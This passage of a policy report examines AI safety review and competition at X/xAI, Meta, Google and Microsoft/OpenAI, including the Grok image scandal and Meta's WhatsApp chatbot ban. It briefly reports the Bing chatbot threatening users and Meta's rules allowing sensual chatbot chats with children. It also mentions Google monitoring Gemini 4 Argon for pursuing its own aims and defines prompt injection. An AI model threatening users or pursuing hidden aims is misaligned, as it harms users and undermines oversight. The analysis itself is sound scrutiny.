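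X may have considered Grok to be outside the scope of the reports. The law covers a platform's service and its "related systems", a term it does not define. Yaşar argues that Grok probably qualifies because users encounter it as part of X, and because xAI announced when it bought X that it would combine the two companies' data, models and staff. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. Yaşar is more cautious because lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for content that users post, not content that a platform generates itself. Only the Commission or a court can settle the question.

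The third report makes the omission harder to explain, because in it X (2025) stated that all products go through safety checks before deployment and that it had a process for spotting new features with a critical effect on risk. X also listed its safety staff among those who worked on the assessment. If the Washington Post's sources are right, X's safety teams were warning management about AI images made by Grok while the company was filing risk reports that left Grok out.

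The two accounts are consistent, but they do not prove that X suppressed the warnings. The former employees' warnings have no exact dates, and some may have come after X finished the report. The report covers July 2024 to June 2025, ending six months before the editing tool reached X. The earliest report is even weaker evidence because it dates from 2023, the year Musk founded xAI. A separate assessment of the editing tool from before its launch would matter most, and the European Commission is investigating whether X wrote one.

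X's report for 2026 acknowledges that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it mostly describes the risk as one of content made elsewhere, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). That emphasis is odd, because X's own chatbot account had posted more than a million sexualised images that January. An open investigation gives X a legal reason to be careful about what it admits, so the wording may reflect its lawyers' advice more than its safety staff's views.

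### An engineer's lawsuit

A lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX, by contrast, claims that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, flouted his instructions. The plaintiff, Devin Kim, was one of xAI's first engineers and reported to Ba. He sued in a California state court in June 2026, days before SpaceX's shares were due to be listed. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety, as NDTV reported.

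According to the complaint, Ba said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Financial Express reported that Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented measurements of a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid audits that EU law required, and that Musk eventually had to intervene. Ba allegedly dismissed Kim just before Kim was to present his safety findings. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for a university post. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when these reports appeared.

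These are allegations by Kim, who is seeking damages and now leads an AI safety nonprofit. He left three months before the editing tool reached X, so he was not there for that decision. Still, the suit complicates any account in which an owner overrules cautious engineers to get more content for a social network. Kim alleges that the pressure to release came from a manager at the developer who wanted a model that performed well, and managers at an independent developer could want the same.

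Kim's account and the Washington Post's can both be true. An owner may ask for both safety testing and more user time, and leave managers to guess which matters more. Their guess will depend partly on what the owner rewards. But if Musk wanted testing and did not get it, the problem was how xAI carried out his instructions, and selling X to someone else would not have fixed that.

### Where the investigations stand

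On 19 September 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including about antisemitic posts the chatbot had made that summer, according to IT-Online. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that officials are examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding them. The Commission opened the case because these risks "seem to have materialised", according to the announcement, but it has not yet found a breach.

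The case was still open on 3 December 2026, and no preliminary findings on Grok had become public. inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, published that day, lists every company the Commission had fined under the DSA. X's only fine was an earlier one of €120 million over its blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Any penalty over Grok could face the same opposition. Outside auditors may not provide findings of their own in the meantime, since many decline to judge matters that regulators are investigating.

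Ofcom opened its own investigation in January 2026. By October it had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had met its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, including its duty to assess the risk of illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. During the inquiry Ofcom discovered that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of its investigation to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints.

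Both regulators have more power over X than over Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom could not investigate images made within the standalone service because British law does not fully cover chatbots. The EU law has a similar gap. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* describes this as regulatory arbitrage, since functions that X removes under pressure can remain available on Grok's own site. Ofcom still persuaded the developer to block UK users from making or viewing pornographic images on standalone Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with Ani and other companions.

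California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also opened an investigation by February 2026. Vergnolle cites claims by private plaintiffs that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and failed to install standard industry safeguards.

French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If the suspicion proved correct, it would be direct evidence that common ownership created a conflict of interest, because the person with authority over Grok's safeguards would have profited as an owner of X from leaving them weak.

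Almost a year after the images appeared, neither the EU nor Ofcom has fined X over them, so these two proceedings have added no fines to its harm share. X and xAI may still pay later, but a manager deciding in December 2025 whether to launch the tool could reasonably have expected any payment to come late.

### Common ownership or one company's management?

In the simple model of the previous section, common ownership of a platform and a developer makes no difference to a release that both would have approved separately. X's safety staff objected to the tool, but its managers had reasons to approve it and might well have done so even if X had been independent. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. X has also always allowed consensual adult content. Most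 of the harm fell on the people in the photographs, whom X would have to compensate only if a court ordered it to.

However, an independent X would have had to find that supplier. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on making or editing images that could sexualise children or celebrities. An independent platform would therefore probably have ended up with a stricter model, unless it had deliberately picked Grok. X's owner had its own model to promote, so it was unlikely to choose another supplier's.

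The owner also benefited through both X and Grok. While X's traffic reached its record, average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Musk controlled the company that received both the traffic and the downloads, and he used X to boast about Grok's place in the app rankings. Any publicity can increase an app's downloads, so the rise does not prove that anyone planned the scandal, but it does show why the joint owner had more to lose by stopping the tool than either company would have had alone.

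Some of the expected benefits of integration did not appear. X's safety teams did not know whom at xAI to warn. X could have switched off image editing on 1 January without asking an outside supplier, but it left the function open to all users until 8 January. The Times estimated that Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day over that period.

Common Sense Media found that Grok's account on X had weaker content rules than the Grok app and was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. An independent platform would usually want stricter rules on the public account, because users may blame the platform for what the chatbot posts there. This is some evidence that X's deployment review was not making the model safer for a public network. But the tests covered many kinds of content and do not establish who chose the weaker rules or why.

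Other failures could have happened at a developer that owns no social network, including understaffing the safety team, training the model on sexual material and designing a jealous companion to keep people talking. The Grok app is the closest comparison, because X's public threads played no part in it. The app let users in some countries make sexualised pictures of real people even after X had blocked the Grok account on its platform from doing so. Apple and Google, which are separate companies, kept the app in their stores throughout. Grok's permissiveness therefore seems to have started with the developer, while X made the results public and spread them to a huge audience. A developer could get the same reach by contracting with an independent network.

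Musk already controlled both companies before the mergers, so comparing the periods before and after them does not isolate the effect of common ownership. The public evidence is therefore not enough to separate that effect from the effect of this particular owner. Google and Meta also own both platforms and AI developers, and neither has had a scandal of this kind on the same scale, so common ownership alone is probably not enough to cause one.

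The investigators may be able to determine whether common ownership contributed to the launch, because they can demand internal records. If X's staff assessed the editing tool's risks and recommended against launching it, but an executive responsible for both companies overruled them, common ownership would look like an important cause. If X's own managers approved the tool because they wanted the traffic, an independent X might have done the same. If nobody assessed the tool at all, the investigators would next need to establish whether X demanded more from outside suppliers than from xAI.

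## Safety review at Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta and Google also put their own models on their own platforms, so their records show how common ownership works under managers other than Musk. Microsoft, by contrast, used a model from OpenAI when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and the two companies had a joint board to review such models.

### Meta's rules for chatbot conversations

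In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta defined in more than 200 pages which chatbot replies its staff and contractors should accept when building and training its AI products. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, according to Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz.

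Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, extra reviewers help because they make different mistakes, but here several departments of one company accepted the same rules.

More testing would not have solved the problem, because a tester who checks a chatbot's replies against written rules will pass any reply the rules permit. The document included the caveat that the permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A company needs to define the worst reply it will tolerate, but that doesn't explain why Meta's rules permitted chatbots to flirt with children.

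In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, distinguished between a platform letting users post troubling material and producing it itself. Meta has long decided which user posts to tolerate. If its staff applied the same tolerance to its own chatbot, owning social networks may have made its chatbot rules looser, though this is speculation.

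Outside pressure seems to have prompted the change. Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters sent questions in early August, before the article appeared. The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with users of all ages, so the passages apparently stayed in place through three months of bad publicity. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in 2023, accused the company of leaving the rules alone until Reuters exposed them. The timing broadly supports that charge, but it is not enough to support his conclusion that Meta has no regard for child safety.

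Court records include a warning from Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global policy, that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of AI companions. Clegg asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", and predicted a backlash. In effect, he was pointing to the harm Meta itself would bear across both the chatbot and its social networks, but Meta's rules still permitted such conversations.

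The records come from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, which alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected tighter controls on minors' use of the chatbots. Meta says the state picked documents selectively and argues that the records show Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. In both accounts, the decision rested with Zuckerberg, who is in charge of the chatbots and the platforms.

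NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions. Automated review may be more consistent than human review, but it removes an employee who could raise concerns with a senior manager. Automation does not explain the chatbot rules, however, because human staff approved them.

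### Google's model cards

Google tests its Gemini models itself and uses them in Search and many other products. Google (2026) describes an internal launch review that covers both models and products, followed by gradual expansion to new regions and languages. Outsiders learn about the results mainly from model cards, which describe how a developer built and tested a model.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" without a model card. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, criticised the "meager" information in the card. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had broken its promises to governments, and that a fuller technical report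 would follow with the final version.

In August, British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" over a commitment it had made at an international AI summit, according to Fortune (2025).

Google maintained throughout that it had tested the model before release, and the late card does not prove otherwise. But until the card appeared, nobody outside Google could check what it had tested or how the model had performed. Common ownership is also hard to blame for the delay, because OpenAI, which no platform company owned outright, published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late in the same period.

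Google's record has since improved. In Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, the card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model in Search and its chatbot app. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, the day Google made that model generally available. These are the dates of each card's latest update, so both cards were out by launch day and may have been published earlier. The list alone does not show which other cards were late, because a listed date can be well after a card first appeared. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card, for example, is dated 27 June 2025, more than two months after its first version.

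The documents have also become longer. Google wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that the card contained more information than earlier ones. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon has 14 pages, and the separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217, including sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Length is a poor measure of quality, though. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that many of the scores were impossible to interpret. Google also switched between two older models as the baseline, which helped Argon come out ahead. It reported that its adversarial testing results "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers can't judge this without knowing how demanding the thresholds are. Mowshowitz still welcomed the detail and found no sign of extreme danger.

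The improvement may be partly due to regulation. The EU, California and New York have all adopted rules for developers of the most advanced models, so Google might have published more regardless of who owned it.

### The limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model without releasing it to the public. Google gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners and its own staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, Google wanted to strengthen four safeguards before a wider release:

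- protection against misuse
- resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file hijack the model
- monitoring for signs that the model was pursuing aims of its own
- the sealed environments in which Google runs the model

The trusted partners received a version without the usual limits on cyber work, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had the model. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google also promised to adjust its safeguards in response to their feedback. Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers thirteen days after the announcement.

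Google had strong reasons to release Argon quickly. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised a new top model for June, but Google then cancelled that model and fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Argon would also eventually run most of Google's services. Google still withheld it from the public, which is some evidence that a joint owner can tolerate a delay for safety.

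Thirteen days is not long, however, and Google had other reasons to wait. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for accessing models before release, so a reviewer from outside the company was also involved. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* cites a Bloomberg report that some people at Google feared the model would not match its rivals. A limited release to security experts was also good publicity for a model that Google was selling partly on its cyber skills. Google may also have been genuinely concerned about safety. Its product lead, Tulsee Doshi, said the staged release gave the company more confidence.

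The wait probably did little harm to Google's platforms, because Google could keep running Search and its other products on older Gemini models. A company that owns both platforms and a model developer therefore has more time for testing if its older model is adequate than if a new feature depends on the new model.

### The joint board at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. As Microsoft (2023) explained to the British government, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams documented in detail for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, where it could add filters and other safeguards and measure whether they worked.

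In principle, this arrangement combined the developer's knowledge of the model with a check by a second company. The joint board also seems to have had some power to refuse approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt in which Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes a dispute from the winter of 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

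Whether the joint board rejected the other two enhancements or had not reached a decision on them, it had not automatically approved everything. But OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee Altman, relied on him to tell them about the joint board's decisions, and according to Hagey he gave them the wrong information.

Microsoft allegedly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the accusation in a 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. He said he had been told about the tests, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. By his account, the board did nothing to stop a wider release after learning of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely.

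Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this when the article came out, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI models. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was skeptical, noting that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft rejected it.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, gave similar testimony that year at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The test therefore probably took place, although all three accounts could come from the same few people at OpenAI.

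Campbell was concerned that the companies needed reliable habits before more powerful models arrived, but she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. She also testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products over time, though no platform company owned it outright. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that its approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this a "speculative opinion".

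In the India case, Microsoft was apparently in more of a hurry than OpenAI. When the platform is in more of a hurry than the developer, the developer's veto works only if the platform cannot go ahead alone. Microsoft ran the computers on which OpenAI built its models, and a rule requiring joint approval would not physically prevent Microsoft from using a model without OpenAI's approval.

### The Bing launch

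Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which its developer, OpenAI, did not release under its own name until five weeks later, on 14 March.

Before the launch, Microsoft says, it and OpenAI did extensive adversarial testing of the model, followed by many rounds of tests on the chatbot itself. Some testers posed as attackers, while others used it as ordinary people might. Microsoft also gave the chatbot instructions to guide its behaviour, added filters and links to its sources, and admitted users in stages.

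Within days of launch, users published long conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it declared its love for a New York Times columnist. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges, because the strange replies tended to come late in long chats. Microsoft could fix the problem quickly, but the testing had not led it to impose this limit before launch.

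The limited preview worked better than the tests. It exposed far fewer people to the faulty chatbot than a full release would have, and Microsoft learned from those users what to change. An integrated company can release a product in stages just as easily, as Google later did with Argon. It is less clear what the joint board contributed. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety processes rarely seemed to slow anything down, and the Bing launch is consistent with his account.

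### What the two companies do now

Microsoft kept a large minority stake in OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, but it is unclear whether their joint board still reviews anything. Each company has its own safety review bodies. OpenAI (2025) describes an internal advisory group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to management, and a committee of directors that oversees major releases.

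In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads that committee and that it has the authority to halt a release. According to The Decoder, the other founding members were the head of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony executive. These directors have jobs or careers outside OpenAI, which should make it easier for them to refuse a release. But they sit on the developer's own committee and, unlike Microsoft, have no platform of their own to protect.

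Microsoft still reviews the models it offers. It says in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft also reports that its staff handled more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 (*2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2025) and reviewed nearly 2,500 features and products in the year to June 2026 (*Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, 2026). These figures measure the reviewers' workload. Judging how strict they were would require knowing how many releases they delayed, changed or refused.

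Microsoft's rules apply the deepest checks mainly to models that it builds or substantially alters. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an outside model gets the first-stage test for dangerous capabilities if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, Microsoft assumes 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers with little or no alteration would fall below this threshold. It would still go through Microsoft's general reviews, but Microsoft would rely more on OpenAI's tests for the gravest risks.

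Microsoft now develops models for its own platforms, as Google and Meta do. Its account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, describes the kind of review that X apparently failed to carry out before it let users edit photographs with Grok. Microsoft first tested the model without safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. It then added filters, tested them with hostile prompts, and used an outside benchmark.

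In a final check on child safety, the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. Microsoft made the filter stricter, which also blocked some harmless pictures. For the next version, staff looked through more than 2,000 images by hand. Separate teams then added safeguards for Microsoft's cloud platform and for Bing's image tool.

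This is Microsoft's own description, in a report meant to build trust. If it is accurate, a company that owns both the model and the platform can still accept a worse product for some users to reduce a risk to children.

The voice version of Phi-4, an earlier Microsoft model, guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as personality or place of origin, in response to 27% of test prompts. An instruction not to do so reduced the rate to 0.4%. Microsoft can add that instruction to any product it runs itself, but it also let anyone download the Phi models, and another company could leave the instruction out. Common ownership makes platform safeguards like this one easier to apply.

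### Comparing the cases

| Case | Owner | Reviewers | Power to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok image editing on X, 2025 | xAI owned both | Safety staff at xAI and X | Could warn management, according to former staff | Millions of sexualised images |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Meta owned both | Legal, policy and engineering staff, chief ethicist | Approved the rules; the chief executive could overrule them | Meta changed the rules after press questions |
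| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Google owned both | Google's staff and outside testers | Google decided | No public access for 13 days |
| GPT-4 in Bing, 2022–23 | Microsoft owned Bing, OpenAI the model | Joint board, then Microsoft | Board could withhold approval, but Microsoft allegedly bypassed it | Hostile replies, then limits on conversations |
| MAI-Image-1, 2025 | Microsoft owned both | Microsoft's staff | Microsoft decided | Stricter filter, by Microsoft's account |

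Review by a second company did not clearly lead to better results. The joint board appears to have withheld or delayed its approval of two changes to GPT-4, but Microsoft apparently went ahead in India without asking for its approval. The Bing chatbot also reached users with a fault that both companies' testers had missed or underestimated. The harm was much smaller than on X, but a rude search assistant is also much less dangerous than a tool for undressing people in photographs.

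Microsoft and OpenAI were never fully independent of each other. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computers, and both stood to gain from a successful Bing. A platform that had several other suppliers and no stake in the developer would have found it easier to reject a model. The weakness of this joint board is therefore not strong evidence against independent review.

The integrated companies differ from one another at least as much as they differ from Microsoft and OpenAI. One possible reason is that Musk and Zuckerberg each run their company and control its shareholder votes, so no one inside can overrule them. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft don't have that power. Another is that X and Meta were offering entertainment and companionship to a mass audience, whereas Google was launching a model for coding and office work. By the time Google released Argon,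 governments were also watching far more closely than in 2023. With five cases, any of these differences could explain the pattern as well as ownership does.

The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. Meta's rules and the India test became known through leaks and lawsuits, which usually follow when something goes wrong. The two more favourable cases, at Google and Microsoft, come largely from the companies' own publicity. Journalists are unlikely to find out when a reviewer quietly persuades a manager to drop a dangerous feature, whether or not the reviewer works for the same company.

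Microsoft's cloud platform could provide a better test, because it offers Microsoft's own models alongside those of OpenAI and other developers. The platform, reviewers and period would be the same, and only the model's owner would differ. If Microsoft's reviewers demanded as many changes to its own models as to outside models with similar test results, that would be good evidence that ownership had not made them lenient. Researchers would need the results of individual reviews, which Microsoft currently holds.

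## How a platform owner favours its own model

A company that owns both a platform and a model developer controls how rival models reach the platform's users. Economists call it self-preferencing when the owner treats its own product better than rivals' products, and foreclosure when it cuts rivals off or raises their costs so that they cannot compete. The best-documented AI case is Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp. The European Commission has ordered Meta to let them back in while the investigation continues, but it has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

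### Five ways to hold back a rival

The bluntest method is to refuse rivals access to the platform. The owner changes its contract terms to bar a rival's chatbot from connecting, and the chatbot stops answering users. Because a refusal is visible to everyone, regulators can prove it more easily than the subtler methods.

An owner can also allow rival chatbots onto its platform but charge a fee their developers cannot afford. Users notice nothing until a rival chatbot leaves the platform or starts charging them. To judge whether a fee excludes rivals, a regulator has to know how much they earn from each message.

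Bundled prices are harder to assess. Meta sells businesses an AI agent that answers their customers on WhatsApp, and one charge of about 4 to 5 cents per message covers both the AI and delivery. Since 1 October 2026, a business that uses another company's AI has paid Meta separately for delivery. Meta (2026) estimates that in Brazil delivery costs 0.68 cents per message, while an outside AI costs about 2 cents for a simple model and 9 cents for a more complex one. To match Meta's total, an outside supplier would have to provide its AI for roughly 3.3 to 4.3 cents. On Meta's figures, only the simple model could compete on price. The price list does not show whether Meta's agent is cheaper to run or Meta is selling it below cost to win customers.

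A less visible method is to let a rival's assistant onto the phone but reserve certain functions for the owner's own, such as waking up at a spoken command. The rival cannot connect to the function, and users conclude that the built-in assistant is better. EU officials addressed this kind of problem on Google's Android in July 2026, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

A platform owner can make its own model the default, which shows users that model first while leaving every rival available. Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp so that people come across it at various points in the app, as escadas explains in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. Rivals see only that few users try them. Favouritism is even harder to detect when an assistant chooses which company's tool handles a request. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, concludes that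 an owner will send more requests to its own tools when it earns more from them, when users are less attentive and when outsiders find it harder to check its choices.

Finally, an owner that supplies rivals with computing or with a model can give them worse service. The rivals' requests take longer, fail more often or hit lower limits, and users blame their apps. A rival may suspect its supplier, but ordinary congestion causes much the same problems. Besanson proposes an audit that would send identical prompts through the supplier's own app and through the connection it sells to others, at the same times of day, for several months. Even a lasting difference could have an innocent cause, because the supplier's app may use search tools or stored answers that outsiders cannot buy.

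In early 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before its successor came out, and some guessed that Anthropic had moved computing power to more advanced models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a general shortage of capacity or a change in what customers were asking for could have produced the same pattern, and nobody had published the measurements needed to tell these explanations apart.

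### When shutting out rivals pays

Besanson also works out when a provider profits from giving rivals worse service. In this analysis, one provider runs an AI model that other companies need for their apps, sells them access, and offers its own app. The provider first sets its fee and the quality of service for each app. Rivals then decide whether to enter the market, the companies choose their prices and how much work to put into their apps, and consumers pick an app or go without.

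An app's quality is a weighted average of the service it gets from the provider and the effort its maker puts in. The weight on service is α, a number between 0 and 1. Worse service for rivals pushes some of their customers towards the provider's own app, but it also makes rivals more likely to give up and stop paying. The provider favours its own app if

α × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *f* × ρ × η ÷ *q*

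Here *m* is the provider's profit margin per customer of its own app, *S* is that app's market share and *s* is each rival's share. On the right, *f* is the fee that each active rival pays, ρ is the probability that a rival is active, and *q* is the quality of service that rivals get, from 0 to 1. The symbol η is the percentage by which ρ rises when *q* rises by 1%. The left side measures the customers the provider gains by favouring itself, and the right side measures the fees it loses.

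If *q*₀ is the quality of service for the provider's own app, the gap is

*q*₀ − *q* = [α × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) − *f* × ρ × η ÷ *q*] ÷ γ

where γ measures how steeply the cost of good service rises. The provider chooses *q* as well, so its value has to satisfy a further equation:

γ × *q* = *f* × ρ × η ÷ *q* − α × *m* × *S* × *s*

As an invented example, suppose the provider's own app has half the market and four rivals have 10% each, with α = 0.8, *m* = 2, *f* = 0.14, ρ = 0.8, η = 0.5 and γ = 1. The last equation then gives *q* = 0.2, because 0.056 ÷ 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.2. The left side of the condition is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the right side is 0.28. The gap is therefore 0.2, and the provider's own app gets service of 0.4, twice as good as its rivals'.

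| Fee per rival | Gain from favouring itself | Fees at stake | Rivals' service | Own app's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

With market shares and the other inputs held constant, a fee of 0.48 removes the incentive, because the provider would lose as much in fees as it gained from extra customers. Halving the margin on its own app would also remove it. If access is free, the provider has no fees to lose and shuts its rivals out altogether.

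Free access therefore gives rivals less security than it seems to. Before October 2025, WhatsApp charged AI companies nothing for their chatbots' replies, so Meta gave up no fees on those replies by removing the chatbots. It could have lost users, which the model leaves out. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). But those people could use ChatGPT's own app and still message friends on WhatsApp, so Meta probably risked losing few of them.

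Exclusion also makes little commercial sense for a company that relies on selling access to its models. Anthropic earned about 80% of its revenue from businesses and developers in early 2026 and 20% from its own chatbot. Besanson estimates that it had almost no incentive to give those customers worse service to promote the chatbot. The incentive is also weaker where customers use software that can switch between several companies' models, because they will leave sooner if the service gets worse.

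The provider's best strategy can change once rivals depend on it. In a two-period version of the model, rivals first spend money to build their apps around the provider's service and would later have to pay to switch. If switching is expensive enough, the provider treats everyone equally at first, then worsens rivals' service until they are barely better off staying. A start-up that expects this may decide not to build its app.

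Besanson's model leaves out competition between providers, and many of its inputs are guesses because nobody has measured them. It is therefore more useful for understanding what makes exclusion attractive than for predicting how much of it will happen.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through Meta's WhatsApp for Business API. Meta designed it for customer service, but OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and smaller companies used it to let people chat with their AI assistants. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would no longer allow general-purpose assistants, though a shop could still use another company's AI to answer customers' questions.

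Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp in two stages, so news reports differ on when the ban began. It applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*. From then on, Meta's own was the only general-purpose assistant left on the platform.

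Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban there. Meta complied but began charging chatbot developers on 16 February 2026. Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* puts the Italian rate at €0.0572 per reply, so a user who received ten replies a day would cost the developer about €17 a month. Few chatbot users pay anything like that much. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month and 50 million paying subscribers, or about one in eighteen.

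The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later published a policy that admitted rivals for a fee. These dates come from the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, mistakenly dated the objections to 6 March, which would be after Meta changed its policy.

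On 15 April the Commission told Meta that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and it extended the case to Italy. Meta had a hearing with officials on 5 May and stopped charging on 13 May. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* describes this as an offer of one free month. The Commission wanted a longer-lasting remedy, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms from before 15 October 2025, including free access, until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest.

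The order is an interim measure, the Commission's first since 2019. To impose one, the Commission must show an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) finds "at first sight" that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 and has abused that position. Meta may still persuade the Commission otherwise before the final decision.

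### Meta's defence

Meta argued that AI companies do not need WhatsApp because they can reach people through app stores, their own websites and partnerships. ChatGPT supports this argument well, since most of its users already used it outside WhatsApp. The argument is weaker for a small company such as Luzia or Poke, which may find it much harder to persuade people to install another app. Excluding AI companies from WhatsApp could therefore do little harm to Meta's largest competitor but a lot to companies that might have become competitors later.

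ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy* reports that Meta also said it had not built its systems for this kind of traffic. Long chatbot conversations could well strain a service designed for order updates. But a limit on the number of messages, or a charge based on the cost of carrying them, would have dealt with the load without removing every rival. Meta's February fee applied to each message, but only for AI companies. Other businesses could still reply to their customers for free.

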